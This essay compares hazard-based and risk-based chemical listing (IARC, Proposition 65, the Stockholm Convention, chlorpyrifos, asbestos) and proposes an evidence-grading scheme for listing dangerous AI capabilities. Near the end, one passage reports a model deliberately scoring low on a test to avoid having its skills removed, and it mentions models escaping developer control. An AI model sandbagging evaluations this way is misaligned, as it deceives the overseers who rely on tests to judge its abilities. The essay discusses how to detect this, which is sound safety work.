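The verdict on glyphosate also had large legal consequences. A Missouri jury awarded John Durnell $1.25 million after he argued that Monsanto should have warned him about cancer from its weedkiller Roundup. On 25 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that federal law bars such claims when the EPA has approved a label without a cancer warning. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, expects the ruling to end the main theory of liability in thousands of cases.

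The EPA's assessment is unsettled. A federal appeals court threw out the human health part of its glyphosate decision in 2022, and the agency is writing a new one. *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (Neeley, 2026) reported in September that the EPA expected to finish early in 2027 and had agreed with the US health department to widen the evidence. In November, researchers at the National Institutes of Health released three analyses that link glyphosate to cancer, according to *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026). *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*, by the blogger Health Nerd (2026), replied that the documents contain no new data and do not support much of a link.

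### The case for each kind of list

The main advantage of a hazard list is that its entries stay valid when exposure changes. A substance that can cause cancer still can after sales fall or a factory installs better ventilation, so nobody has to revisit the entry each time. A hazard list also needs fewer assumptions, because the people compiling it do not have to estimate who will use the substance, how much and for how long. According to the Food Packaging Forum's *hazard based management of chemicals*, ChemSec, a group that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, argues that calls for more data can delay regulation and that the result of a risk assessment depends on the data used. Listing a hazard can also give people warning while exposure is still low, when it is usually cheaper to act.

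The best-known criticism of hazard lists is *Classification schemes for carcinogenicity based on hazard-identification have become outmoded* (Boobis, Cohen and colleagues, 2016). They point out that IARC puts processed meat in the same group as sulfur mustard, a chemical weapon, so the grouping doesn't show people how much exposure to either is acceptable. They argue that such lists cause health scares, cost money and drive useful products off the market, sometimes in favour of less well understood substitutes. Classification was meant to raise a warning flag that led to a fuller evaluation, but they write that in practice the flags "are never removed" and evaluation often stops at classification.

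They also argue that a hazard test can flag far too much. When researchers give rodents the highest dose the animals can tolerate for most of their lives, about half of all chemicals increase tumours. About 60% of the medicines tested this way gave positive results, including cholesterol-lowering statins, although regulators consider these medicines safe for people.

According to the Food Packaging Forum's *IARC replies to critiques*, Dana Loomis and colleagues at IARC replied in 2017 that identifying a hazard is a first step towards assessing and managing risk, and that human studies already reflect real-world exposures. They called the demand for a full risk assessment before anyone acts "a political stance, not a scientific one". Boobis and colleagues answered that IARC's process had encouraged regulators to go straight from identifying a hazard to banning it. But they conceded that hazard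 identification may have some value for poorly tested chemicals, and objected mainly to its use on "data-rich" ones that need regulatory approval. They did not say who should decide when a chemical has enough data.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. One of Boobis's co-authors worked for Syngenta, a pesticide maker, and many of the more than 100 scientists who defended IARC with Pearce had served on its working groups. The critics are right that a regulator should not ban a product merely because it is on a hazard list. That objection concerns how regulators use the list, and it is much weaker where an entry leads only to further study. The concession about poorly tested chemicals also matters for AI, since developers have only a few years of data on most dangerous capabilities and none on models they have yet to build.

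Five years later, in *The codification of hazard*, the critics Doe, Boobis and colleagues (2021) gave a better explanation for the dispute, which they attribute to yes-or-no categories. The dose that causes tumours in animals varies by a factor of up to a billion between carcinogens, and a scheme that only classifies substances as carcinogenic or not leaves out this variation. The critics prefer to sort hazards into several bands by severity and potency, or to calculate a safe dose for each substance when there is enough data. *A new approach to the classification of carcinogenicity* proposes a scheme with three bands.

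OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds already work somewhat like these bands within a listed category. A developer can therefore list a hazard without treating every model that shows a small degree of it as catastrophic.

Risk lists can rank dangers and leave out trivial exposures, which is what someone with a limited budget needs, but the ranking is unreliable if the exposure estimates are wrong. Those estimates either describe current exposure or are guesses about future exposure, and the guesses often come from the company that wants to sell the product.

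### Lists that use both

Several laws combine the two approaches, and they differ in when exposure starts to matter.

Congress requires the US Report on Carcinogens to list substances that are known, or reasonably anticipated, to cause cancer in humans and to which a significant number of US residents are exposed. The statute doesn't say how many people are a significant number. The exposure requirement keeps substances found only in laboratories off the list, but it also loses some of the early warning, because a new carcinogen may not qualify until people are already exposed to it.

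EU chemicals law considers a substance's hazards first and people's exposure to it later. A substance can join the candidate list of "substances of very high concern" for its properties alone, such as causing cancer, or persisting in the environment and building up in living things. The EU categorises carcinogens by strength of evidence, as reachonline.eu's *Classification criteria for substances* shows, and does not consider how much of them is used. Listing brings modest duties, such as telling business customers when a product contains more than 0.1% of the substance by weight. The EU then moves some candidates to a second list of substances that companies may use only with permission. It normally gives priority to substances that persist and accumulate, have widely dispersed uses or sell in high volumes, so a carcinogen used only inside a few sealed reactors can stay on the first list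 for years.

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, lists chemicals by hazard and uses exposure to decide whether a business has to warn people. A business doesn't have to warn about a carcinogen if it can show that a lifetime of exposure at the level in question would cause no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people. Many businesses would rather post a warning than pay for the analysis needed to prove this, so Californians see cancer warnings in car parks and hotels and learn to ignore them.

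California also listed glyphosate under this system in 2017 because of IARC's classification, and set a level of 1,100 micrograms a day, below which no warning was necessary. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that the state could not force companies to print the warning, given how many regulators disagreed with IARC. Glyphosate stayed on the list, but the listing lost its main practical effect.

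The EU's order suits a frontier risk list better than the American report's. If current exposure were a condition of entry, a developer could keep a dangerous capability off its list by not having released it yet, and would lose time it needs to prepare. A first stage that takes little work and considers only hazard, followed by a more demanding stage that also considers exposure, avoids this problem. Proposition 65 adds a useful rule on the burden of proof. A developer that wants lighter safeguards because few people can reach a capability should have to show that few can.

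### Capability as hazard, access as exposure

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of list can matter for AI. In it, capability represents hazard, while access, scale of use and safeguards represent exposure.

Suppose one model can design a pathogen that would kill a million people if anyone built and released it. Only 50 vetted researchers can use the model, and the chance that it leads to an attack in a given year is one in a million. Twenty million people a year discuss their medical treatment with a second model, which persuades one in 100,000 of them to stop treatment. One in ten of those who stop dies.

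| | Pathogen design | Persuading patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from one misuse or failure | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Expected deaths a year | 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 | 20,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/10 = 20 |
| Place on a hazard list ordered by severity | First | Second |
| Place on a risk list | Second | First |

Suppose someone steals the first model's weights and publishes them, and the yearly chance of an attack rises to one in 10,000. Expected deaths rise from 1 to 100, and pathogen design moves to the top of the risk list, although the model has not changed. Even without a theft, persuasion belongs first on the risk list only if the chance of an attack is below one in 50,000, and nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented attack that precisely.

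A sudden jump of this kind is rare with chemicals. A manufacturer has to build plants and find customers before a new substance reaches millions of people, and regulators can watch the volumes grow. Copying a model's weights takes very little time or money, and once the copies are public the developer cannot recall them. Exposure estimates for AI should therefore include what would happen if the weights left the developer's control.

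Model safeguards also deserve less credit than a chemical plant's ventilation or respirators, which workers want to work. Someone who plans to misuse a model wants its refusals to fail, and can remove them if they have the weights. A risk calculation should therefore count a safeguard only at the strength it has against people trying to defeat it.

A model's capabilities are less stable than a chemical's hazards. A molecule has the same structure in every laboratory, but what a model can do depends on its tools, its prompts and how long it may work. A team that finds no dangerous capability in March may find one in the same model in June, after somebody writes better software around it. Hazard lists are therefore less durable for AI than for chemicals. Evidence that a model can do something dangerous remains valid, but a test that fails to show this may soon be out of date.

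Scale is also hard to classify because it can count as part of the hazard or part of the exposure. The example measured persuasion by a single conversation, which made the hazard look small. But no human persuader can hold millions of tailored conversations at once, so it seems wrong to treat that ability as exposure alone. Before comparing persuasion with other capabilities, a developer should state whether it is judging one conversation or a whole campaign.

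Even so, hazard is the better basis for listing a capability, provided the list sets a minimum severity. Without that minimum, the list would be useless, because almost any general ability can do harm under some circumstances, just as half of all chemicals cause tumours in rodents at a high enough dose. Once a capability is listed, exposure can help determine how much protection a particular model needs.

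### Asbestos and the rule that harm must be immediate

A severity threshold does not specify how quickly a harm must occur. OpenAI's fifth criterion covers only harms that are instantaneous or irremediable, and asbestos is a good test of both conditions.

People who inhale asbestos fibres usually notice no effect that day. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, typically appears several decades later and is nearly always fatal. Britain's asbestos imports peaked in the 1960s and 1970s, and the country banned the last common form in 1999, but mesothelioma still killed about 2,500 people a year there in the 2010s.

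A rule that harm must be immediate would have kept asbestos off any list, which is reason enough to reject the rule. It would have excluded asbestos even in the early years, when listing it could have done the most good. If 10,000 new people inhale a substance each year and the disease takes 30 years to appear, 300,000 people will have inhaled it before the first cases arrive, and monitoring will have found nothing wrong in that time.

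Asbestos would probably meet OpenAI's criterion as written, because it causes slow harm with no remedy, but the result depends on when the test is applied. Before the cancers appeared, an assessor could have said that people could easily remedy any harm by no longer using asbestos. That would have protected future workers, but not those who had already inhaled the dust.

A slow harm can be left to ordinary monitoring if people would detect it early enough to prevent most of it and could undo the damage already done. A solvent that gives workers a rash after a month easily passes this test, since they notice the rash, stop using the solvent and recover. Asbestos fails because the diseases it causes usually appear decades after exposure. A developer that relies on ordinary monitoring should have to say what the early signs of harm would be and how it would detect them.

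## Grading the evidence for a harmful capability

A developer that lists capabilities by hazard still has to decide how much evidence of the hazard is enough. The evidence will usually be mixed. It might include a worrying test score, a trial with an unclear result and a plausible account of what an attacker could do. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) often judges similarly mixed evidence, and its published rules for combining it are exact enough for an outsider to check a verdict.

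### How IARC combines three evidence streams

Under IARC's current rules, which date from 2019, a working group meets for about eight days. Separate subgroups first grade the studies of cancer in people, the studies of cancer in animals, and the mechanistic evidence of what the agent does inside cells and bodies. The whole group then combines these grades into one classification.

Evidence from people is "sufficient" if studies link the agent to cancer and the group can rule out chance, bias and confounding (something else, such as smoking, explaining the link) with reasonable confidence. It is "limited" if a causal explanation is credible but the group can't rule out those alternatives. It is "inadequate" if the studies are too weak or inconsistent to support a conclusion either way, or if there are none. A fourth grade, for evidence suggesting that the agent does not cause cancer, requires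 several high-quality studies that agree and cover the full range of known human exposures.

The animal grades have the same names. Evidence is normally sufficient if the agent causes malignant tumours, or a suitable mix of malignant and benign ones, in two species or in two independent studies of one species. One well-conducted study can be enough if both sexes develop these tumours. Benign tumours alone count as limited evidence.

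Mechanistic evidence can be strong, limited or inadequate. Strong evidence requires consistent results from several experimental systems. As with the groups, "strong" describes the evidence, not the potency. The group also records whether the strong evidence comes from exposed people, from human cells or tissues, or only from other experimental systems.

| Cancer in people | Cancer in animals | Mechanism | Group |
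|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any | Any | 1 |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in exposed people | 1 |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong only in human cells or other systems, or weaker | 2A |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in human cells or tissues | 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong in any system | 2A |
| Limited or inadequate | Any | Strong evidence that the agent belongs to a class with a member in Group 1 or 2A | 2A |
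| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | 2B |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong only in other experimental systems, or weaker | 2B |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong in any system | 2B |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in people | 2B |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in people | 3 |
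| All other combinations | | | 3 |

Sufficient evidence in people puts an agent in Group 1 whatever the other evidence shows. Animal evidence alone can put it no higher than Group 2B. The same is true of mechanistic evidence alone, unless it shows that the agent belongs to a class that includes a known or probable carcinogen. If a chemical causes tumours in rats by a process that doesn't occur in people, the working group discounts those tumours, as it did when it removed saccharin from Group 2B.

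Before 2019, working groups usually combined the human and animal evidence first, then used mechanistic evidence to raise or lower the result. IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) recommended considering all three streams together. The advisers also considered merging 2A and 2B because some outsiders found the distinction unclear, but they sharpened it instead. One stream can support 2B, but 2A generally requires two, at least one of which must involve exposed people or human cells or tissues.

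The rules still leave room for judgement. The advisers rejected standard checklists for scoring studies of people because each study has its own flaws. A working group may also depart from the table in exceptional cases if it explains why.

### The key characteristics of carcinogens

Mechanistic studies are difficult to review because a well-studied chemical can have hundreds or thousands of them, each measuring something different. At meetings in 2012, scientists working with IARC looked back over the agents in its first 100 volumes and identified properties that human carcinogens tend to share. Smith, Guyton and colleagues (2015), in *Key Characteristics of Carcinogens as a Basis for Organizing Data on Mechanisms*, published ten. A carcinogen typically has one or more of them:

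1. It reacts readily with DNA and proteins, or the body converts it into something that does.
2. It damages genes.
3. It disrupts DNA repair or makes the genome unstable.
4. It causes epigenetic changes, which alter how genes switch on and off without altering their sequence.
5. It causes oxidative stress, a harmful excess of reactive molecules.
6. It causes chronic inflammation.
7. It suppresses the immune system.
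8. It acts on the receptors through which hormones and other signals control cells.
9. It makes cells able to divide indefinitely.
10. It changes how cells grow, die or get nutrients.

The list of key characteristics of carcinogens gives reviewers a way to search and sort the literature without committing to one theory of how an agent causes cancer. *The key characteristics concept* (Smith, 2025) reports that IARC used the list for 73 agents between 2015 and 2022. Smith warns that it is not a checklist, and that no particular number of characteristics makes a substance a carcinogen. Strong evidence that a chemical causes mutations may be enough to explain how it causes cancer, but oxidative stress is weak evidence by itself because harmless substances cause it too.

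### Two chemicals that mechanism moved up

Ethylene oxide is a gas used to sterilise medical equipment. IARC put it in Group 1 in 1994, after evaluations in 1976, 1984 and 1987 (listed in IARC's *Chemical Agents and Related Occupations*, 2012). The evidence from people was limited. Studies of exposed workers suggested a link with cancers of the blood and lymphatic system, but the working group could not rule out other explanations. The animal evidence was sufficient. The 1994 evaluation (available on IPCS INCHEM) describes lung tumours in mice that inhaled the gas, and leukaemia and brain tumours in rats.

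Under the current table, those two grades alone would put ethylene oxide in Group 2A, but evidence about its mechanism raised the classification. Ethylene oxide reacts directly with DNA, and researchers had found similar genetic damage in exposed workers and exposed animals. Lynch (2022) notes that IARC "relied heavily on" this mechanism.

However, the mechanism does not show how much ethylene oxide is dangerous. Everyone has some in their body, partly because the body makes it. Lynch estimates that the body makes as much as a person would get from breathing air with 0.13 to 6.9 parts per billion, while outdoor air contains about 0.2 parts per billion.

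PFOA is a long-lasting "forever chemical" that manufacturers used in stain-, oil- and water-resistant coatings. IARC classified it as possibly carcinogenic in 2014 and as carcinogenic to humans (Group 1) in November 2023. The human evidence was limited both times. According to IARC's *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) and Perfluorooctanesulfonic Acid (PFOS)* (2025), four studies linked PFOA to kidney cancer, three of them in partly overlapping populations, while two others found no overall link. Two studies linked it to testicular cancer, one of them weak.

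The animal evidence was sufficient because both sexes of rat developed tumours in one well-conducted study. Zahm, Bonde and colleagues (2023), in *Carcinogenicity of perfluorooctanoic acid and perfluorooctanesulfonic acid*, describe tumours of the liver and pancreas in males and of the uterus in females. They also summarise the mechanistic evidence from exposed people. Mothers with more PFOA in their blood had children with different epigenetic marks on certain genes, and some of these differences lasted into adolescence. People with higher exposure also had more infections and weaker responses to vaccines. These findings match the fourth and seventh key characteristics, and together with the rat study they put PFOA in Group 1.

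The same working group put a related chemical, PFOS, in Group 2B. Its mechanistic evidence was also strong in exposed people, but the evidence on human cancer was inadequate. The animal evidence was limited because only female rats had more tumours in the relevant study. If the males had developed them too, the rules would have moved PFOS straight to Group 1. A single experiment can make an uncomfortably large difference, and anyone who copies IARC's scheme should expect similar jumps.

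*Understanding IARC's PFOA and PFOS carcinogenicity assessments* (2024), a critical commentary, argues that IARC overstated the evidence for both chemicals, partly because the associations in people were weak and inconsistent. IARC acknowledged the inconsistency for PFOA and followed its own rules. But PFOA now has the same label as tobacco, "carcinogenic to humans", although the evidence from people is sufficient for tobacco and much weaker for PFOA. An AI scheme should publish the grade for each stream of evidence next to the overall result.

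### The objection that mechanism flags too much

The American Chemistry Council represents chemical manufacturers, and one of its staff attended the advisers' 2018 meeting as an observer. In *The Revised IARC Monographs Preamble Fails to Meet Current Scientific Benchmarks*, the council objects that harmless substances can also show the key characteristics, so a chemical's profile cannot distinguish carcinogens from non-carcinogens. It also complains that IARC urges caution about oxidative stress but not about other characteristics that need it just as much. The council would prefer reviewers to propose a specific pathway from chemical to cancer and test the evidence for each step.

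Suppose 100 of 1,000 chemicals cause cancer, and a laboratory signal appears in 90% of the carcinogens and 60% of the rest. The signal would appear in 90 chemicals that cause cancer and 540 that don't, so six out of seven positive results would be false.

The best evidence for the objection is *How well can carcinogenicity be predicted by high throughput "characteristics of carcinogens" mechanistic data?* (2017). The researchers tried to use results from large automated screening programmes to distinguish chemicals the EPA had classified as cancer hazards from those it had classified as posing no cancer hazard. They matched the tests to seven key characteristics in the same way as IARC. Their predictions were no better than chance, whether they used the characteristics singly or together. *The breadth of the ten key characteristics of human carcinogens* adds that the original paper on the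 characteristics does not openly discuss how differently species process the same chemical.

Samet, Chiu and colleagues (2019) defend the revised rules in *The IARC Monographs* without mentioning the council. Most of them helped write the rules. They point out that the characteristics come from observations of known human carcinogens, and argue that a broad search avoids a narrow focus on one favoured pathway. They also note that cancer studies in people and lifetime studies in rodents may exist for only a fraction of the agents people are exposed to. They agree that oxidative stress needs caution, and expect scientists to learn more about which characteristics matter most.

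IARC's rules also partly address the problem the 2017 study found. They describe large screening programmes as a way to choose chemicals for further testing, and treat the results as additional or supporting evidence. The study therefore shows that screening data are a poor basis for a verdict, but it has much less bearing on evidence from exposed people, which led IARC to reclassify PFOA.

The council is right that evidence of mechanism alone can put a substance on the list, as it did with PFOS. Such a substance gets only the "possibly" label, so the damage is modest if regulators treat that label as a reason to investigate. The same problem arises with AI, because tests of general abilities such as planning will flag almost every good model.

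### Why IARC stopped saying "probably not"

IARC used to have a Group 4, for agents that were probably not carcinogenic to humans. Smith and Perfetti (2019), in *An approximated one-quarter of IARC Group 3 (unclassifiable) chemicals fit more appropriately*, counted 499 agents in Group 3 (not classifiable) and only one in Group 4, the nylon ingredient caprolactam. Even that classification involved no studies of cancer in people. The evaluation on IPCS INCHEM cites animal studies suggesting that caprolactam does not cause cancer, although it had damaged chromosomes in human blood cells in the laboratory.

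The 2019 revision merged Group 4 into Group 3. The IARC advisers reasoned that the agency reviews only suspected agents, so there is almost always some evidence suggesting a hazard. They also considered it nearly impossible to firmly establish that an agent poses no hazard, because that would require studies of every susceptible group, relevant exposure and type of cancer. Working groups can still write that an agent is well studied and shows no sign of causing cancer, but the agent stays in Group 3.

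The American Chemistry Council objects that IARC will now never clear a chemical, however much reassuring evidence there is. Smith and Perfetti estimate that about a quarter of Group 3, roughly 125 agents, would fit better in Group 4. The objection is fair as a criticism of the labels, because Group 3 now combines chemicals that scientists have barely studied with chemicals that have passed many good tests. The advisers' reasoning is still correct, because scientists can show that an agent does not cause a particular cancer in a particular population at the doses they studied, but cannot extend that finding to every cancer and every person.

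The advisers also asked working groups to consider how informative each study is, meaning how likely it was to find an effect if one existed. A small study that ends after two years would probably miss a cancer that takes 20 years to develop. AI tests need the same scrutiny. If a model fails a task in 300 independent attempts, the tester can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 1%. Someone who can make 10,000 attempts might still succeed about 100 times.

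### A proposed grading scheme for AI

The following scheme is an original proposal, and no developer or regulator uses it. It grades the evidence for the claim that a current or foreseeable frontier model could materially help to cause severe harm in a given capability area. The evidence falls into four streams.

| Stream | Sufficient | Limited | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | Severe harm has happened, and investigators have good evidence that a model contributed materially | A model contributed to a smaller harm of the same kind or to a serious attempt, or its part in a severe harm is credible but unproven | No cases, or records too poor to show what the model did |
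| Controlled trials with people | Two independent randomised trials show a gain of a size fixed in advance, on a difficult step in the threat model, over people with ordinary tools | There is a credible gain, but from one trial, a small sample or a task far from the real one | No trials, conflicting results on the same task, or trials too small to detect a gain that matters |
| Model evaluations | Two independent teams find that a model performs the difficult steps at expert level, on realistic tasks absent from its training data | The model does well on exam questions or other substitutes, or only one team has tested it | No tests, or tests with no clear connection to the harm |
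| Threat models | Every step from access to severe harm has supporting evidence, and outside specialists have tried to find the gaps | The pathway is coherent, but at least one important step is an assumption | Nobody can describe the pathway in enough detail to check it |

The grades combine as follows:

| Result | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Established | Sufficient incidents, or sufficient trials together with a sufficient threat model |
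| Probable | A sufficient threat model, together with limited incidents, limited trials or sufficient evaluations |
| Possible | Less than Probable, but with a sufficient threat model, sufficient evaluations, or at least limited evidence from incidents or trials |
| Unresolved | Everything else |

This rule gives mechanism a bigger role than IARC does. Without a sufficient threat model, only severe harm that has already happened can take a capability above Possible. A rat with a tumour already has the disease in question, but an AI trial does not produce the severe harm itself. A test score or trial result is therefore relevant only if someone can show how the measured ability would lead to that harm. This requirement also answers the council's objection, because a general ability such as planning cannot reach Probable until someone explains what it would add to a particular attack.

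A capability with an alarming trial result but no good threat model still counts as Possible, so the requirement does not exclude dangers that nobody yet understands. Such a capability would suit a provisional category, where the developer's first task would be to work out how it could lead to harm.

The scheme also departs from IARC by letting a capability be graded Probable on the basis of evaluations and a threat model, without evidence from people. IARC requires human evidence at this level because a rat may respond differently from a person, whereas a model evaluation tests the model itself. For dangers in which the model acts alone, such as escaping its developer's control, there may be no human user to study.

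There is no grade for safety. A developer with reassuring results would publish them and state their limits: the model, tools, participants and tasks used, and the smallest effect the test could have detected.

### Biological weapons as a test case

Help with biological weapons is a good test of a grading scheme because all six lists compared earlier include it. A scheme that graded it Unresolved would probably be too strict.

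No well-known biological attack has depended on a model's help, so the incident evidence is inadequate. Earlier attacks without AI are relevant to the threat model instead.

The trials are more informative, but their results differ by task. In 2025 Anthropic asked people to write plans for obtaining a biological weapon. Those who could use its Claude Opus 4 model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. In a 2026 study by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without them.

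In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that together represented a procedure relevant to biological weapons. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. About 5% of those with models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without, or roughly four people compared with five. The trial found no significant difference between the groups.

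The Active Site result is a useful corrective to the written tests, because laboratory work demands practical skills that those tests do not measure. But it is weak evidence that models give no help. With groups of this size and so few people finishing, the trial could reliably detect a difference only if the success rate with models reached roughly 22%, about three times the rate without them. Overall, the trial evidence is limited. Models clearly helped with planning and computer work, but nobody has shown a comparable gain in laboratory work.

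The evaluation evidence is also limited, at least on the strict definition above. In SecureBio's 2025 test of practical virology knowledge, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. But answering a question about a failed experiment is easier than rescuing the experiment.

The threat model has the strongest support. The Soviet Union produced anthrax on an industrial scale, and an accidental release from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists and wanted to kill many people, but its biological attacks in the 1990s failed. The two cases suggest that biological weapons can kill many people, that some groups want to use them, and that lack of skill has been an obstacle. A knowledgeable and patient adviser would plausibly reduce this obstacle, and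 the trials support this for planning.

A sufficient threat model and limited trials give a grade of Probable. This seems right, because it supports listing biological weapons even though no one has demonstrated the full danger. Requiring a grade of Established would keep the category off the list until there were much stronger laboratory trials or an attack had taken place.

However, the result depends heavily on the threat model. A sceptic could argue that the decisive step, from better advice to a working weapon, is still an assumption. The threat model would then be only limited, and the result would fall to Possible. Outsiders can't easily settle this because developers have good reasons not to publish the details, so reviewers with access to the confidential material would have to assign the grade and publish it without revealing anything dangerous.

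### Where AI evidence differs from cancer evidence

Scientists derived the key characteristics of carcinogens from agents already known to cause cancer in people. There is no comparable set of AI capabilities that have caused severe harm, so nobody can look back to see which test results preceded it. Testers can do this only for smaller harms. For example, they could check whether models that do better on cybersecurity exercises are also used in more successful break-ins. A strong correlation would make the exercises more credible, although it might not hold for far larger attacks.

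Evidence about AI also ages much faster. The Active Site trial used models from mid-2025, and stronger ones were available when its results appeared in 2026. Positive findings can remain valid, but negative ones should expire when a substantially stronger model or a better set of tools appears. Trials with people take months, so their results will nearly always be out of date, and developers will have to use quicker evaluations to judge whether an old result still holds.

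Lastly, a model, unlike a chemical, can behave differently because someone is testing it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in December 2024 that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead to its skills being removed. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, since a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one on a well-designed task. Testers can train a copy of the model to succeed at similar tasks, which makes deliberate failure harder to sustain. They can also compare the model's scores when the test is obvious with its scores when the test looks like ordinary work. If the scores differ and the testers can't explain why, they should not treat the low ones as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

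## Adding an entry

Besides an evidence grade, a listing requires someone to propose the entry and someone to decide whether the evidence justifies the burden of adding it. Procedures for listing chemicals vary greatly in speed. Adding one solvent to an American list took more than eleven years, while diplomats added a group of nerve agents to a treaty in about thirteen months.

### The Stockholm Convention's sequence

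The Stockholm Convention, the treaty on persistent pollutants, began with 12 chemicals and has a fixed sequence for adding more. A member state first submits a proposal. A committee of 31 experts screens it against the criteria in Annex D. If the chemical passes, the committee writes a risk profile under Annex E to assess whether the chemical is likely to travel far enough, and do enough harm, to warrant global action. If so, the committee evaluates possible control measures under Annex F, including their social and economic effects. It then makes a recommendation, and the member states decide.

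The Stockholm Convention's *Information Requirements and Screening Criteria* sets out four criteria. A chemical must meet all of them, but it can meet each in more than one way.

| Criterion | Numerical test | Other evidence the committee can accept |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life above two months in water, or above six months in soil or sediment | Evidence that the chemical otherwise lasts long enough to justify concern |
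| Build-up in living things | Concentration in aquatic species more than 5,000 times that in their surroundings; without such data, a log Kow above 5 | High toxicity, high build-up in other species, or monitoring of wildlife |
| Long-range transport | Half-life in air above two days, if models or chemical properties suggest that it travels by air | Measurements of the chemical far from its sources |
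| Harm | None | Evidence of harm to health or the environment, or toxicity data that suggest it |

Log Kow measures how much more readily a chemical dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, than in water. A chemical with a value of 5 dissolves 100,000 times more readily in octanol, so it tends to collect in body fat.

OpenAI also requires all five of its criteria to be met, but gives only one way to meet each. The Stockholm approach makes it less likely that one missing measurement will exclude a dangerous chemical, but it gives the committee a lot of discretion. FAO's *Pesticide Registration Toolkit*, a guide for national regulators, calls the transport and harm criteria "to some extent subjective" and leaves them out of its screening tool.

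The treaty also has a rule on scientific uncertainty. Once the committee concludes that global action is warranted, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not prevent the proposal from proceeding". IPEN, a network that campaigns against toxic chemicals, relied on this rule during the review of the insecticide chlorpyrifos. IPEN's *POPRC19 Interventions* (2023) adds that the treaty does not require a formal risk assessment at this point. Opponents therefore cannot block a proposal by demanding proof, but the rule does not establish how much evidence is enough.

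### Chlorpyrifos, from proposal to ban

Farmers have used chlorpyrifos since 1965. It affects the developing nervous system in animal studies, and studies of people suggest the same effect. The European Union proposed it for the Stockholm list in June 2021, and the committee agreed in January 2022 that it met the screening criteria.

Chlorpyrifos would have struggled to qualify for listing on the numbers alone. The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee's *Risk profile for chlorpyrifos* (2023) gives half-lives from a few days to several years, depending on the conditions. Concentrations in fish were generally 1,000 to 2,000 times those in the water, well below the threshold of 5,000, although some young fish exceeded it. Models did not predict that chlorpyrifos would travel long distances, but researchers had found it in Antarctic air and in Arctic seals and polar bears. The committee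 gave more weight to these measurements than to the models. It also reasoned that even moderate build-up may be a serious concern when a chemical is so toxic.

The next step took longer. In September 2022 the committee could not agree on whether chlorpyrifos was likely to do enough harm far from its sources to warrant global action, so it postponed the decision. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024), some members had questioned how severe the effects were. The committee adopted the risk profile in October 2023 and recommended a ban in September 2024, with seven exemptions for uses such as controlling locusts and protecting rice.

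The member states agreed to the ban in early May 2025, with 22 exemptions according to Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention*. Some delegates objected that exemption requests made this late avoided scientific review, while others cited food security and a lack of proven alternatives. The United Nations notified governments of the change on 16 December 2025 in *Amendments to Annex A* (2025), which gave them a year to opt out. For most governments that do not opt out, the ban takes effect on 16 December 2026, five and a half years after it was proposed.

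World use was about 50,000 tonnes a year, so farmers and others may have applied nearly 200,000 tonnes between the proposal and the vote. The committee used the extra year to gather evidence on the point in dispute. But the process has no overall deadline, and short-chain chlorinated paraffins, another group of chemicals, spent ten years under review.

The delay can be much worse when a few governments can block an entry. The Rotterdam Convention requires exporters of listed chemicals to have the importing country's informed consent. Its members agreed in 2006 that chrysotile, the most common form of asbestos, met the criteria for listing. But listing requires consensus, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) records that six governments opposed it again in May 2025, leaving chrysotile off the list nineteen years after that agreement. At the same meeting,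 members also failed to list chlorpyrifos, days after the Stockholm Convention's members had voted to eliminate it.

### Eleven years for 1-bromopropane

Adding a substance to the US list of hazardous air pollutants is easier. Any person may petition the EPA to add one. The agency must list a substance if its emissions or presence in the air "are known to cause or may reasonably be anticipated to cause" harm to health or the environment. The EPA has 18 months to answer a complete petition in writing, and it may not refuse merely because it lacks staff or time.

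The EPA added nothing to the list between 1990 and 2022, even though these rules look generous. The first addition was 1-bromopropane, a solvent used to clean metal and electronics and to make adhesives. The Halogenated Solvents Industry Alliance, a trade group, petitioned to add it in October 2010, and New York State's environment department did the same in November 2011. The trade group's members had a commercial interest in the listing, because the EPA already regulated several competing solvents.

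The EPA asked for more data, which the trade group supplied in November 2012, but did not declare the petitions complete until February 2015. The 18-month review period began then, more than four years after the first petition, and ended in August 2016. The EPA published its draft reasons in January 2017, then extended the comment period to October at the request of Albemarle, a manufacturer that disputed the emission estimates. Albemarle sent no further information during the extension. The EPA granted the petitions in June 2020, almost four years late.

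EPA's *Granting Petitions To Add 1-bromopropane (Also Known as 1-BP) to the List* (2020) cites tumours in several tissues in two rodent species, and harm to the nervous and reproductive systems. In 2016, 55 facilities reported releasing more than 313 tons of 1-BP into the air. The petitioner used a model to estimate that the highest lifetime cancer risk near any site was 38 in a million. Israel Chemicals, a manufacturer, argued that the EPA should drop the cancer concern because a new mouse study had found no mutations. The EPA replied that many carcinogens do not work by causing mutations, and that the other harms justified listing anyway. It read the law as requiring a likelihood of harm, not "concrete proof of actual harm".

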